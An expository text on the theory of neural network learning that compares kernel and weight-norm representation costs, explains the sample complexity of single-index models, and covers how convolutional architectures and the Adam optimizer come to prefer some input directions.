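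The kernel norm can be far larger than the weight norm, even for a single ReLU unit max(0, w·x). The unit can be approximated by spreading weight evenly over the directions within 60 degrees of w. If these make up a fraction ε of the sphere, p must equal 1/ε there for the weights to average one. The weight norm, the average of |p|, is then 1, but the squared kernel norm, the average of p², is 1/ε. In 10 dimensions, ε is about 6% and the squared kernel norm is 17. In 100 dimensions, ε is about one in 20 million, so the squared kernel norm is 20 million. Other ways of writing the same function can at best halve these figures. Narrowing the range of directions around w makes the approximation more accurate, and as it approaches the exact unit, the kernel norm grows without limit while the weight norm remains 1.

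Bach also gives a smoothness condition for a finite kernel norm on the sphere, which is that the function has bounded derivatives up to an order that grows as half the dimension. For ReLU units that means 7 derivatives with 10 inputs and 52 with 100, and a function with a kink doesn't have two bounded derivatives. As a practical counterpart, *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier result for Gaussian inputs and hidden weights fixed at random values. In that setting, approximating one ReLU unit can require a number of units, or output weights, exponentially large in the dimension.

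Controlling the weight norm also gives better guarantees on how fast the error falls with the number of examples n. For a learner that does this, Bach's error bound falls as n^(−1/(d + 3)) if nothing is known about the target, but as n^(−1/4) if the target depends on one unknown direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound in 10 dimensions takes about 8,000 times as many examples in the general case and 16 times as many in the single-direction case. If the target is a sum of a few ReLU units, it takes only four times as many.

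### Total curvature

Ordinary training with an L2 penalty on the weights controls their norm. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights a and its offset by a positive number, and dividing its output weight c by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, the unit's penalty ½(c² + |a|²) is smallest when |c| = |a|, where it equals |c||a|. A network that fits the data with the smallest L2 penalty therefore also has the smallest sum of |c||a| over its units.

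For functions of one variable, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found exactly what this sum measures. If the offsets carry no penalty and the hidden layer can be as wide as necessary, the smallest cost of a function f is the larger of two numbers:

∫ |f''(x)| dx and |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)|

The integral is the total curvature, or the total amount by which the slope changes. The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit changes the slope at one point, by an amount equal to its output weight if its incoming weight has size one. The second derivative of f therefore determines how much output weight is needed at each bend. The only remaining choice is between units that open to the left and units that open to the right, which affects the overall slope.

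The slope of one ReLU unit changes once, from 0 to 1, so both numbers are 1 and the representation cost is 1. The function |x| has a representation cost of 2. So does the straight line x, although it has no curvature, because representing it takes two units, max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This lets us rank the four functions that fit the points x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with y = x. Adding sin(πx) to the straight line costs at least 6π, about 19, and adding 7 sin(πx) costs at least 132. The lowest-cost functions are straight from the first point to the last. Savarese and colleagues proved that, for any set of points, joining neighbours with straight segments minimizes the cost if the end slopes are well chosen, though other functions often have the same cost. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same 10 points, and both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 with visibly different curves.

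The one-variable formula also gives the minimum weight norm needed to represent a single-direction function g(w·x), for any unit vector w and any input dimension d. A network for g(w·x) can point all its units along w, so its minimum norm is at most that of a network for g. Conversely, along the line through the origin in direction w, a unit with weight vector a behaves like a one-variable unit with weight a·w, and |a·w| is at most |a|. Restricting any network for g(w·x) to that line therefore gives a network for g whose norm is no larger, so the two minimum norms are equal.

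On Gaussian data, nearly all values of w·x lie between −4 and 4. Over that range, the weight-norm penalty is 4.7 for sin(w·x) and 126 for sin(5w·x). The penalty grows as the square of a wave's frequency, so it still favors slow variation, but the ratio between these two penalties is 27 whether the input has two dimensions or a thousand.

For functions that vary in several directions, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, obtained the corresponding formula with the Radon transform, the operation behind medical CT scans. It integrates a function over every flat slice w·x = b of the input space. Differentiating the result d + 1 times with respect to b gives, roughly, the amount of crease the function has along each slice. The cost is the total of the absolute amounts. (Ongie and colleagues allow one linear unit free of charge,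 which removes the correction for end slopes.)

Ongie and colleagues show that this norm is not a kernel norm. If two ReLU units f and g with different directions each have norm 1, then f + g and f − g both have norm 2. Every kernel norm satisfies ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², but here the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

Some simple-looking functions require a large weight norm. For a round bump of fixed height, the required norm is inversely proportional to the radius. In two or more dimensions, a piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region generally requires an infinite norm. Ongie and colleagues give a two-dimensional example that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a small weight norm, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent with a finite norm.

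Parhi and Nowak proved that finite networks attain the minimum in this many-variable setting, and they later extended the norm to deep networks by adding up the norms of the layers. Ganguli and Constantinescu apply the deep norm to a sawtooth. One layer can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and repeating the fold L times gives 2ᴸ⁻¹ teeth with a total norm of at most 6L. With L = 10, the sawtooth has 512 teeth and a deep norm of at most 60, whereas its norm with one hidden layer, which equals its total curvature, is about 2.1 million. Ganguli and Constantinescu prove that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 4ᴸ for regression with the fixed NTK, but only polynomially in L for the best possible method.

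With one hidden layer, the weight norm does not by itself favor functions that depend on few directions. Two ReLU units that each have a penalty of 1 have a total penalty of 2, whether they point the same way or are perpendicular. Parkinson's slides *Finding Low-Rank Functions Using Linear Layers in Neural Networks*, from a talk on joint work with Ongie and Willett, show that adding linear layers before the ReLU creates this preference. The extra layers don't change which functions the network can represent, but they change the L2 penalty for each function. With two extra linear layers and the penalty averaged over the layers, two perpendicular units still have a penalty of 2, but two units along one direction have a penalty of only √2, because each added layer can pass on a single number. As the number of linear layers grows, the penalty comes close to the number of directions the function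 uses.

### How many examples it takes to find w

Even when a good network with a small weight norm exists, gradient descent may not find it. Bach's learner builds the network by repeatedly adding the best next unit, and finding that unit is NP-hard in general. Ganguli and Constantinescu note that gradient descent fails to fit the sawtooth even for moderate L.

Most of the difficulty in learning a single-direction target comes early in training, when the units are still nearly perpendicular to w. Let a be the weight vector of one unit, kept at length one, and let m = a·w be its overlap with the target direction. At a random start, m is about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 for d = 1,000 inputs. How strongly the gradient then pulls a towards w depends on the Hermite expansion of the profile g, which writes a function of a Gaussian variable as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. The information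 exponent is the smallest degree k ≥ 1 with a non-zero term in this expansion. It is 1 for sin(t), the ReLU and the sharp step, 2 for cos(t) and t², and 3 for t³ − 3t.

If the exponent is k, the part of the loss that depends on a is proportional to −mᵏ when the overlap m is small, so the pull towards w is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. At m = 0.03, the pull is about 1 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3, up to constants.

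Noise in SGD also opposes the pull. Suppose each step uses one new example and has size η. The step raises m by about ηmᵏ⁻¹ on average and moves a randomly in the other d − 1 directions. Rescaling a to length one then shrinks m by about η²dm, so the overlap grows only if η is below roughly mᵏ⁻²/d. At that step size, doubling the overlap takes about d/m²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ steps, which is dᵏ⁻¹ when m = 1/√d. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved this count, up to logarithmic factors, in 2021. For k = 1, the pull is strong from the start and about d examples are enough.

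Once the overlap is no longer small, estimating w to within an error ε takes only about d/ε further examples under mild conditions, according to *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025). With w known, learning the profile is a one-variable problem. A fixed kernel does not learn w, and needs about dˡ examples to learn the part of the target at each degree ℓ.

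So a network can learn sin(w·x) in 1,000 dimensions from on the order of a thousand examples. This includes the degree-3 part, which a fixed kernel would need on the order of a hundred million examples to learn. The table compares methods in 1,000 dimensions for targets whose lowest term has degree k, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Information exponent k | Fixed kernel, dᵏ | SGD on new examples | SGD on a smoothed loss |
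|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10³ | 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10³ |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |

The last column comes from a method by Damian and colleagues that averages the loss over a sphere of weight vectors around the current one. The averaging lowers the count to dᵏᐟ², the least possible for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of x.

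### Getting below the information exponent

Methods that use the labels in other ways can do better still. For example, if y = t³ − 3t with t = w·x, the information exponent is 3, so y has no correlation with t or with t² − 1. But y² does correlate with t² − 1 (the average product is 36), so squaring the labels lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.

Gradient descent can apply such a transformation to the labels by itself if it uses an example twice. The first step adds a multiple of yx to the weights. When the same x comes back, its weighted sum contains a term proportional to y. The activation is nonlinear, so the second gradient depends nonlinearly on y. Dandi and colleagues used this in 2024 to show that reusing a batch can overcome the limit set by the information exponent. Replacing squared error with another loss can have the same effect.

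The generative exponent is the information exponent that remains after the best transformation of the labels. It is the smallest k for which the label helps predict the k-th Hermite polynomial of t. It is never larger than the information exponent, and it is 1 or 2 for every polynomial profile. Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent k is larger than 1, two broad classes of efficient algorithm need about dᵏᐟ² examples, and they gave a method that reaches this limit. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), nobody had previously matched the limit for k of 3 or more by training a network with gradients. The paper gives a gradient method for two-layer networks that does so up to logarithmic factors.

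Joshi and colleagues explain these counts through rotational symmetry instead of the Gaussian distribution. Single-direction problems with a given profile are all rotations of one another, so the analysis splits the information in the labels by harmonic degree ℓ. Using degree ℓ alone takes about dˡᐟ² examples and dˡ computing steps, both divided by the strength of the signal at that degree. A good algorithm uses whichever degree needs the fewest examples or steps. The explanation holds for any isotropic inputs.

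For Gaussian inputs, the cheapest degree turns out to be 1 or 2, even when the exponent k is large. This is surprising, because a profile such as t³ − 3t has no degree-1 Hermite term. But for an input of length r in d dimensions, its degree-1 harmonic part is

3(r²/(d + 2) − 1) · (w·x)

The bracket is positive for inputs longer than average and negative for shorter ones, so the linear signal cancels over the whole dataset. An algorithm can recover the signal by giving long and short inputs opposite signs. The length of x carries no information about w, and when x has 1,000 coordinates, r² typically differs from 1,000 by only about 45, but this small variation is enough to recover the signal.

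Plain SGD hardly uses the input's length. Joshi and colleagues find that it behaves almost as if it used only the degree-k harmonics, which explains why it needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples. Smoothing the loss suppresses the high degrees, so degrees 1 and 2 dominate early in training. Scaling every input to length one, a common step in preparing data, removes the useful variation in length and raises the best possible computing time from about dᵏᐟ²⁺¹ to dᵏ, or from d⁴ to d⁶ when k = 6. For isotropic inputs that are not Gaussian, Joshi and colleagues also construct cases in which no single method seems to need both the fewest examples and the least computation.

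The number of examples needed depends on the profile's exponent but not on the direction w. For two profiles with different exponents, this number can differ by a factor of a million. A w with few non-zero entries can make the problem much easier, but only for some methods that are not rotation-equivariant.

### Fast waves hide their direction

The information exponent can mislead because it depends only on which terms are zero. Both sin(w·x) and sin(5w·x) have exponent 1, but the degree-1 term of sin(5w·x) is so small that the constant in front of d becomes enormous.

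The difficulty is more general than a weak first term. With squared error, the gradient with respect to a parameter θ, averaged over new inputs, is twice the average of (f − f*) ∂f/∂θ. The target f* affects this gradient only through the average of f* ∂f/∂θ, which measures how well the target correlates with a function that doesn't depend on w. Learning w by gradients therefore requires targets with different w to correlate differently with the same function.

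Fast waves along different directions are barely correlated unless the directions are close. On standard Gaussian inputs, the average product of two waves of frequency r, sin(r w·x) and sin(r v·x), is exp(−r²) sinh(r² w·v) for unit vectors w and v. When w·v = 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees, this average is 87% of its value for identical waves at frequency 1, but only 8% at frequency 5. At frequency 5 and 60 degrees, it is less than a hundred-thousandth of that value. In 1,000 dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the possible targets are nearly uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate noticeably with more than a few of them.

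By the same formula, any function with mean square 1 has a squared correlation with sin(5w·x) of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, averaged over random w. Sampling noise from n examples contributes about 0.5/n. The gradient at a typical point in training therefore carries almost no information about w until it averages over about 30 billion examples. If the frequency grows in proportion to √d, the bound becomes exponentially small in d.

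Shamir proved a general version in 2018. For periodic profiles and smooth enough input distributions, a gradient method with slightly inaccurate gradients follows nearly the same path whatever w is, unless it takes exponentially many steps. The proof averages over all directions, and the equivariance of training extends the average to each one, so fast waves are equally hard to learn in every direction. The difficulty has little to do with what the network can represent, since it can represent sin(5w·x) with a total weight size of only 126. The result doesn't rule out other methods. Some algorithms succeed only when the labels are exact, and Joshi and colleagues assume noisy labels in their lower bounds partly to exclude them.

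### What training does to the other directions

Once the units lean towards w, the network becomes less sensitive to everything perpendicular to w. Paccolat and colleagues measured this in 2020 on classification tasks where the label depended on only a few of the input directions. In networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, gradient descent made the first layer nearly insensitive to the uninformative directions. This compression grew roughly as the square root of the number of training examples. With large starting weights, which keep a network in the kernel regime, no compression occurred. Regression with the network's kernel frozen at the end of training did better than regression with its initial kernel.

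Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, describe the same loss of symmetry through distances. A hidden layer turns each input into a list of activations, and they measure how far this list moves when the input moves a little. In a very wide network with random weights, this distance follows a highly symmetric pattern over the input space. Training on a classification task breaks the symmetry by magnifying the areas along the boundaries between classes, so nearby inputs on opposite sides of a boundary get activations that are further apart. For a sharp step in w·x, the magnified area is the region around w·x = 0. They also found this magnification in deep networks trained on images, where no single direction determines the label.

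Training only a few hidden units may give much of the benefit of training them all. In the two-layer networks studied by He and colleagues, some hidden units train and the rest keep their random weights. In 5 dimensions, with random weights poorly matched to the target, training about 4.1% of the units gives 90% of the improvement in their error bound that training all of them would give. This is an approximation result, which assumes that the trainable units end up well placed and doesn't show that gradient descent would place them well. In their experiments, on networks of up to 15 layers, the first few trainable units mostly brought a fast gain and the last ones added little.

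### When learned features beat a fixed kernel

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their own NTKs on two kinds of synthetic target and on CIFAR-10 photographs. The synthetic targets were staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, and multi-index functions, which depend on a few directions of the input. On both, a fully connected network and its kernel did about equally badly up to roughly 1,000 training examples, after which the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

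Ganguli and Constantinescu found the same split by type of target. On parities of a few bits out of many, a standard two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's. On smooth targets, whose amplitude is all at low frequencies, the kernel did as well as the network or better. This agrees with the comparison of norms, since a smooth function of low degree has a modest kernel norm, and learning special directions doesn't help when the target has none.

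A large change in the kernel is poor evidence that the change helped. Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones, which contain no pattern that carries over to new inputs. On CIFAR-10, the distance the kernel moved during training didn't distinguish the two cases. On staircase functions it did from about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and left the test error largely unchanged. Measures based on the last hidden layer were no more reliable. A network can completely change its features to memorize noise, and it can predict well while barely changing them if the starting kernel already suits the target.

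## Architectures and optimizers that prefer some directions

The proof that a fully connected network learns equally well in every direction doesn't cover convolutional networks, which restrict how they combine pixels, or training with Adam. Changing the architecture and the optimizer separately shows what each contributes to a preference for some directions.

### A thousand versions of one easy task

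Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built classification tasks that differ only in direction. Each input is a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers. For a unit vector v and a label y of +1 or −1, the input is

x = yv + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 3 in every direction perpendicular to v and zero along v. The projection v·x therefore equals the label, and a linear rule solves the task. The task is still hard because the signal has length 1 and the noise has length about 96. Changing v rotates the whole task, so every version is equally hard for a fully connected network trained with SGD.

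The experiments used waves of brightness that run across the image at different frequencies and angles for v. Several convolutional networks were trained on 10,000 examples of each version. Nearly all fitted the training images almost perfectly but classified new images well only for some waves. DenseNet, a very large network, succeeded on only a few. Logistic regression solved every version. With much weaker noise, the number of training steps needed still varied greatly from wave to wave.

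With randomly chosen directions instead of waves, the networks' accuracy was nearly the same for most directions. A random direction is a mixture of all the waves, so the easy and hard waves average out. Testing only random directions would therefore not have revealed the convolutional networks' preference.

### What pooling does

Most image networks contain pooling layers, which shrink the image by replacing each small block of values with one value, such as the average. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across the waves. Removing pooling gives a network more capacity, so excess capacity can't explain the earlier failures.

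Averaging a row of four pixels in pairs turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1) but turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0), so the fast pattern disappears. Pooling also makes some different patterns look the same, so noise from one can cover the signal in another.

Pooling can slow learning even when no information is lost. In a simplified linear model, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues placed a trainable filter in front of the pooling layer, so the filter could undo any shrinking. The curvature of the loss along a pattern was still proportional to the square of the factor by which pooling scaled that pattern. If pooling shrinks a pattern to a tenth of its size, the curvature is a hundredth as large. Gradient descent then takes about a hundred times as many steps, because the learning rate has to stay small enough for the strongest patterns.

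### Neural anisotropy directions

An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are perpendicular unit vectors, ranked by how easily the network separates data along them. Training a network on each direction in turn to measure this ranking would be very slow, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated it from untrained networks.

Suppose two inputs, x and x + v, have opposite labels. The network's outputs for them differ by about v·∇ₓf, where ∇ₓf lists how much the output changes with each input number. Averaging the square of this difference over random initial weights gives

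vᵀCv, where C = average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

If vᵀCv is small, few random networks give the two inputs very different outputs. The share of networks whose squared output difference exceeds a value η is at most vᵀCv/η. The neural anisotropy directions are the eigenvectors of C, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

If the output in the four-pixel example is a weighted sum of the two pair averages, with standard Gaussian weights, then C has eigenvalue 1/2 for (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, and eigenvalue 0 for the differences within each pair.

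With these directions as v in the original task, accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, whereas it had not fallen steadily with the frequency of the waves. Some of ResNet-18's preferred directions combined many separate frequencies, so "low frequencies first" only roughly describes what such a network prefers across an image.

The ranking also matters for real photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 images so that the component along the first direction moved to the last, the second to the second-to-last, and so on. The rotation destroyed no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell considerably. The rotation would not have affected a fully connected network trained with plain gradient descent.

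In another experiment, they hid a faint mark in each training image that revealed its class. When the mark lay along one of the first directions, a ResNet-18 learned little else and did badly on unmarked images, but when it lay along one of the last, the network did almost as well as usual.

A follow-up connected the ranking to the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, measured how well a target matches a network's kernel at the start of training by its alignment, the average of f*(x)K(x, x')f*(x') over pairs of inputs. For an eigenfunction with variance one, the alignment is its eigenvalue. They proved that for the linear target u·x on standard Gaussian data, it is

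|Bu|²

where B is a matrix of averaged second derivatives. Each entry gives how fast the output's sensitivity to one input number changes as one parameter changes. For a single linear unit a·x, B is the identity matrix, so every direction has alignment 1. For the four pooled pixels, the alignment is 1/2 or 0, matching the eigenvalues of C.

Convolutional networks did better on the directions that this formula ranked higher. They did much better than the same networks with their kernels frozen at the start of training. The frozen kernels did much better than the networks on a different set of targets, made from the signs of the kernel's eigenfunctions on photographs. The initial kernel predicted which tasks in each set were harder, but not how well a trained network would do on them.

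### Circles on a plane

All these targets were linear along some direction. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) used a curved one in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*. The two classes form concentric circles on a plane inside a high-dimensional input space, and every direction perpendicular to the plane contains only noise. A fully connected network with at least one wide enough hidden layer learned the task whatever the plane's orientation. The much larger ResNet18 seldom learned it when the plane was randomly oriented.

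To explain this, they averaged the matrix C over Gaussian inputs and called the result the average geometry, G. They proved that G is a multiple of the identity for ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections, whether the layers are fully connected or convolutional, so these networks start out equally sensitive to every direction. ResNet18 has both pooling and skip connections, and the eigenvalues of its G differ by orders of magnitude.

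They then asked how G changes when training begins. For a fully connected network with one very wide hidden layer and high-dimensional inputs, they proved that the change is proportional to the covariance matrix S of the data. For a linear convolutional network that averages over the whole image at the end, the change is proportional to GSG. They conjecture that the change is approximately proportional to GSG for other architectures too.

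Suppose the data have variance one in every direction, and G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 along two directions. GSG then has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, so the network's sensitivity changes 10,000 times more slowly along the second direction. If one axis of the plane with the circles lies along such a direction, the network hardly responds to changes along that axis. In the experiment, ResNet18 learned the circles only when both axes lay along directions with large eigenvalues. Otherwise, it fitted the training set using noise in other directions.

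It is also a conjecture that these directions stay nearly fixed throughout training. The evidence comes from experiments on four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, which splits an image into square patches. On nearly isotropic data, the fully connected network did about equally well in all directions, whether the label depended on the projection linearly, quadratically or through a sine. The other three networks were less accurate in directions where G has smaller eigenvalues. On photographs, accuracy fell sooner for the quadratic and sine labels than for the linear ones, so a target is harder to learn when it is complicated as well as dependent on a direction with a small eigenvalue.

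Movahedi and colleagues also gave networks a choice between a linear clue and a circular one. The linear clue is simpler, and the networks used it when it lay along a direction with a large eigenvalue. As the researchers moved it to directions with smaller eigenvalues, the networks relied more on the circular clue. So in these architectures, a preference for some directions can outweigh the preference for simple functions.

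### How distance between pixels splits a degree

A convolutional network without pooling has the same average geometry in every direction, but it is not rotation-equivariant. The difference appears for polynomials of degree 2 and above. Xiao used polynomials to show that a fully connected network learns x₀x₁ and x₀x₈ at the same speed, and proved how convolutional layers make these speeds differ in the infinite-width limit.

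Suppose the input is a row of 256 pixels. The first layer splits them into 64 patches of four, and each of the next three layers joins groups of four neighbours, leaving 16 units, then 4, then 1 (ignoring the many channels at each position). In this network's kernel, the first layer averages the four products xᵢxᵢ' within each patch, and each later layer averages over the four neighbours it joins. After each averaging step, the nonlinearity multiplies the averaged terms together, producing terms of higher degree.

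Each of the three later averaging steps makes a term from one patch four times smaller, for a total factor of 64. Averaging inside the patches also shrinks a product of two pixels by a factor of four per pixel, or 16. If both pixels are in the same patch, the eigenvalue is therefore about 1/(64 × 16), or 1/1,024. If they are at opposite ends of the row, their terms pass through the three steps separately before they are combined, and the eigenvalue is about 1/(64 × 64 × 16), or 1/65,536. A fully connected network averages over all 256 pixels at once, so the product of any two different pixels has an eigenvalue of about 1/256², which is also 1/65,536.

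In Xiao's theorem, the eigenvalue is d raised to minus a "learning index", which is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. The frequency index grows with the degree. The spatial index grows with the length of the shortest tree of connections joining the relevant patches to the output, and is zero for fully connected networks. The number of examples and the training time needed are both about the inverse of the eigenvalue. The table leaves out constant factors, and the theorem is exact only as the number of inputs goes to infinity.

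| Target | Examples, fully connected | Examples, convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two pixels in one patch | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| Product of two pixels in patches that the second layer joins | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Product of two pixels at opposite ends | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Degree-5 harmonic within one patch | about 10¹² | 65,536 |

The kernel still treats some directions alike. It depends on each patch only through an inner product, so applying the same rotation to a patch's four pixel values in both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged. All linear functions also still share one eigenvalue, about 1/256, which is consistent with the near-equal accuracy that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw on linear tasks after removing pooling.

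A convolutional network of this type learns the linear parts of sin(w·x) and sin(v·x) equally easily, but not the cubic parts. If w picks out pixels from a single patch and v spreads over the whole row, the cubic part of sin(w·x) takes about 4,096 examples to learn, while some of the cubic terms of sin(v·x) take about 17 million, as they would in a fully connected network.

Xiao tested the predictions with 256 inputs and about 330,000 training examples. A fully connected network with four hidden layers learned only the targets of degree 1 and 2. A four-layer convolutional network also learned a degree-5 target within one patch. Kernel regression followed the predicted order well. Networks trained by SGD followed it less well and learned a product of distant pixels more slowly than expected, which Xiao could not explain.

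Xiao also analysed pooling over the whole image at the end of the network. If the target doesn't change when the image shifts, pooling over w positions reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of w. Pooling doesn't shorten training when data are unlimited, because it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

### Adam and the bent boundary

Changing the optimizer can break the symmetry even in a fully connected network. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages m of the gradient and s of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by about −ηm/√s, where η is the learning rate. If both averages covered only the current step, m/√s would be +1 or −1, and every weight would move by exactly η. This simplified rule is called sign gradient descent.

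Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the two kinds of optimizer on points in a plane. Points labelled −1 form one cluster, and points labelled +1 form two. For example, the −1 cluster might be centred at (−2.90, 0) and the +1 clusters at (2.66, 1.15) and (2.66, −1.15), with variance one in each coordinate. The best boundary between the classes bends around the −1 cluster.

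Researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, with output weights fixed at +1 or −1, using the average of −y f(x) as the loss. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps learns a straight decision boundary, x₁ = 0, while sign gradient descent learns a bent one. In their experiments, Adam also learned a bent boundary.

Gradient descent and sign gradient descent give different results because they treat the second coordinate differently. For a unit with output weight +1 that points along (0.6, 0.8), the average gradient step is proportional to (1.24, 0.10). For its mirror image along (0.6, −0.8), it is (1.24, −0.10). Gradient descent changes the first coordinate about twelve times as much as the second, so both units turn towards (1, 0). Sign gradient descent ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries and changes both coordinates by equal amounts, moving the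 units along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The units with output weight −1 end up pointing along (−1, 0) under either rule. With many units, sign gradient descent gives the boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which bends at the origin.

The bent boundary is closer in shape to the best one, but with these cluster centres both boundaries misclassify about 0.3% of new points, because few points lie between them. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the bent boundary makes fewer errors when the two +1 clusters are far enough apart compared with the noise. They also report that Adam beat SGD on six benchmark datasets in which a simple but misleading feature predicts the label.

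### A rotation of 5.6 degrees

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the clusters in the example above by π/32 radians (5.6 degrees) and trained the same kind of network on them. Adam now learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent learned.

After the rotation, the two units' average steps are proportional to (1.23, 0.22) and (1.25, 0.02). The second coordinate of the mirror-image unit's step has changed from slightly negative to slightly positive, so sign gradient descent now moves both units along (1, 1). A unit that points more steeply downwards may move along (1, −1) at first, but this turns it until the second coordinate of its step also becomes positive. Eventually all the units with output weight +1 point along (1, 1) and the rest along (−1, −1), so the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0.

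This boundary is tilted by 45 degrees, although the data turned by only 5.6 degrees, and it misclassifies about 3% of new points. The boundary from gradient descent turns with the data and still misclassifies about 0.3%.

DePavia and colleagues proved that for any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees, some arrangement of clusters leads sign gradient descent to a straight boundary that doesn't depend on the angle. Smaller rotations require stricter conditions on the clusters. The clusters in the example meet these conditions at 45 degrees but not at 5.6 degrees, so the evidence for the smaller rotation is experimental, from a run with 10,000 points. The experimental result didn't change when they added offsets to the network and also trained the output weights. They tested rotations only on these synthetic clusters, so it is unknown whether Adam's gains on the benchmark datasets depend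 on the axes in the same way.

### Training in coordinates that turn with the data

DePavia and colleagues remove Adam's sensitivity to rotation by deriving its coordinates from the loss. Before training, they sample many weight settings from a distribution with no preferred direction, compute the gradient g of the loss at each one, and average the matrices ggᵀ. Adam then trains the network using the eigenvectors of this average as the coordinate axes for the weights.

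Rotating the data rotates all these gradients, and the new axes rotate with them, so the loss in the new coordinates is the same function as before the rotation. Any deterministic method that uses only gradients therefore takes the same steps, and the boundary it learns is the old one, rotated with the data. The proof covers fully connected networks of any depth. The same argument extends to two existing optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP.

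In the experiments, Adam with the new coordinates learned a bent boundary at every angle tested, but only when ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero, was also raised from 10⁻⁸ to 3. With ε that large, Adam's step sizes depend much more on gradient sizes, as in gradient descent. Raising ε without changing the coordinates gave nearly straight boundaries, even on the unrotated data.

The plain method also takes a lot of memory and compute, because the averaged matrix has one row and one column for each trainable weight. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Shampoo and SOAP avoid this by using much smaller matrices for each layer.
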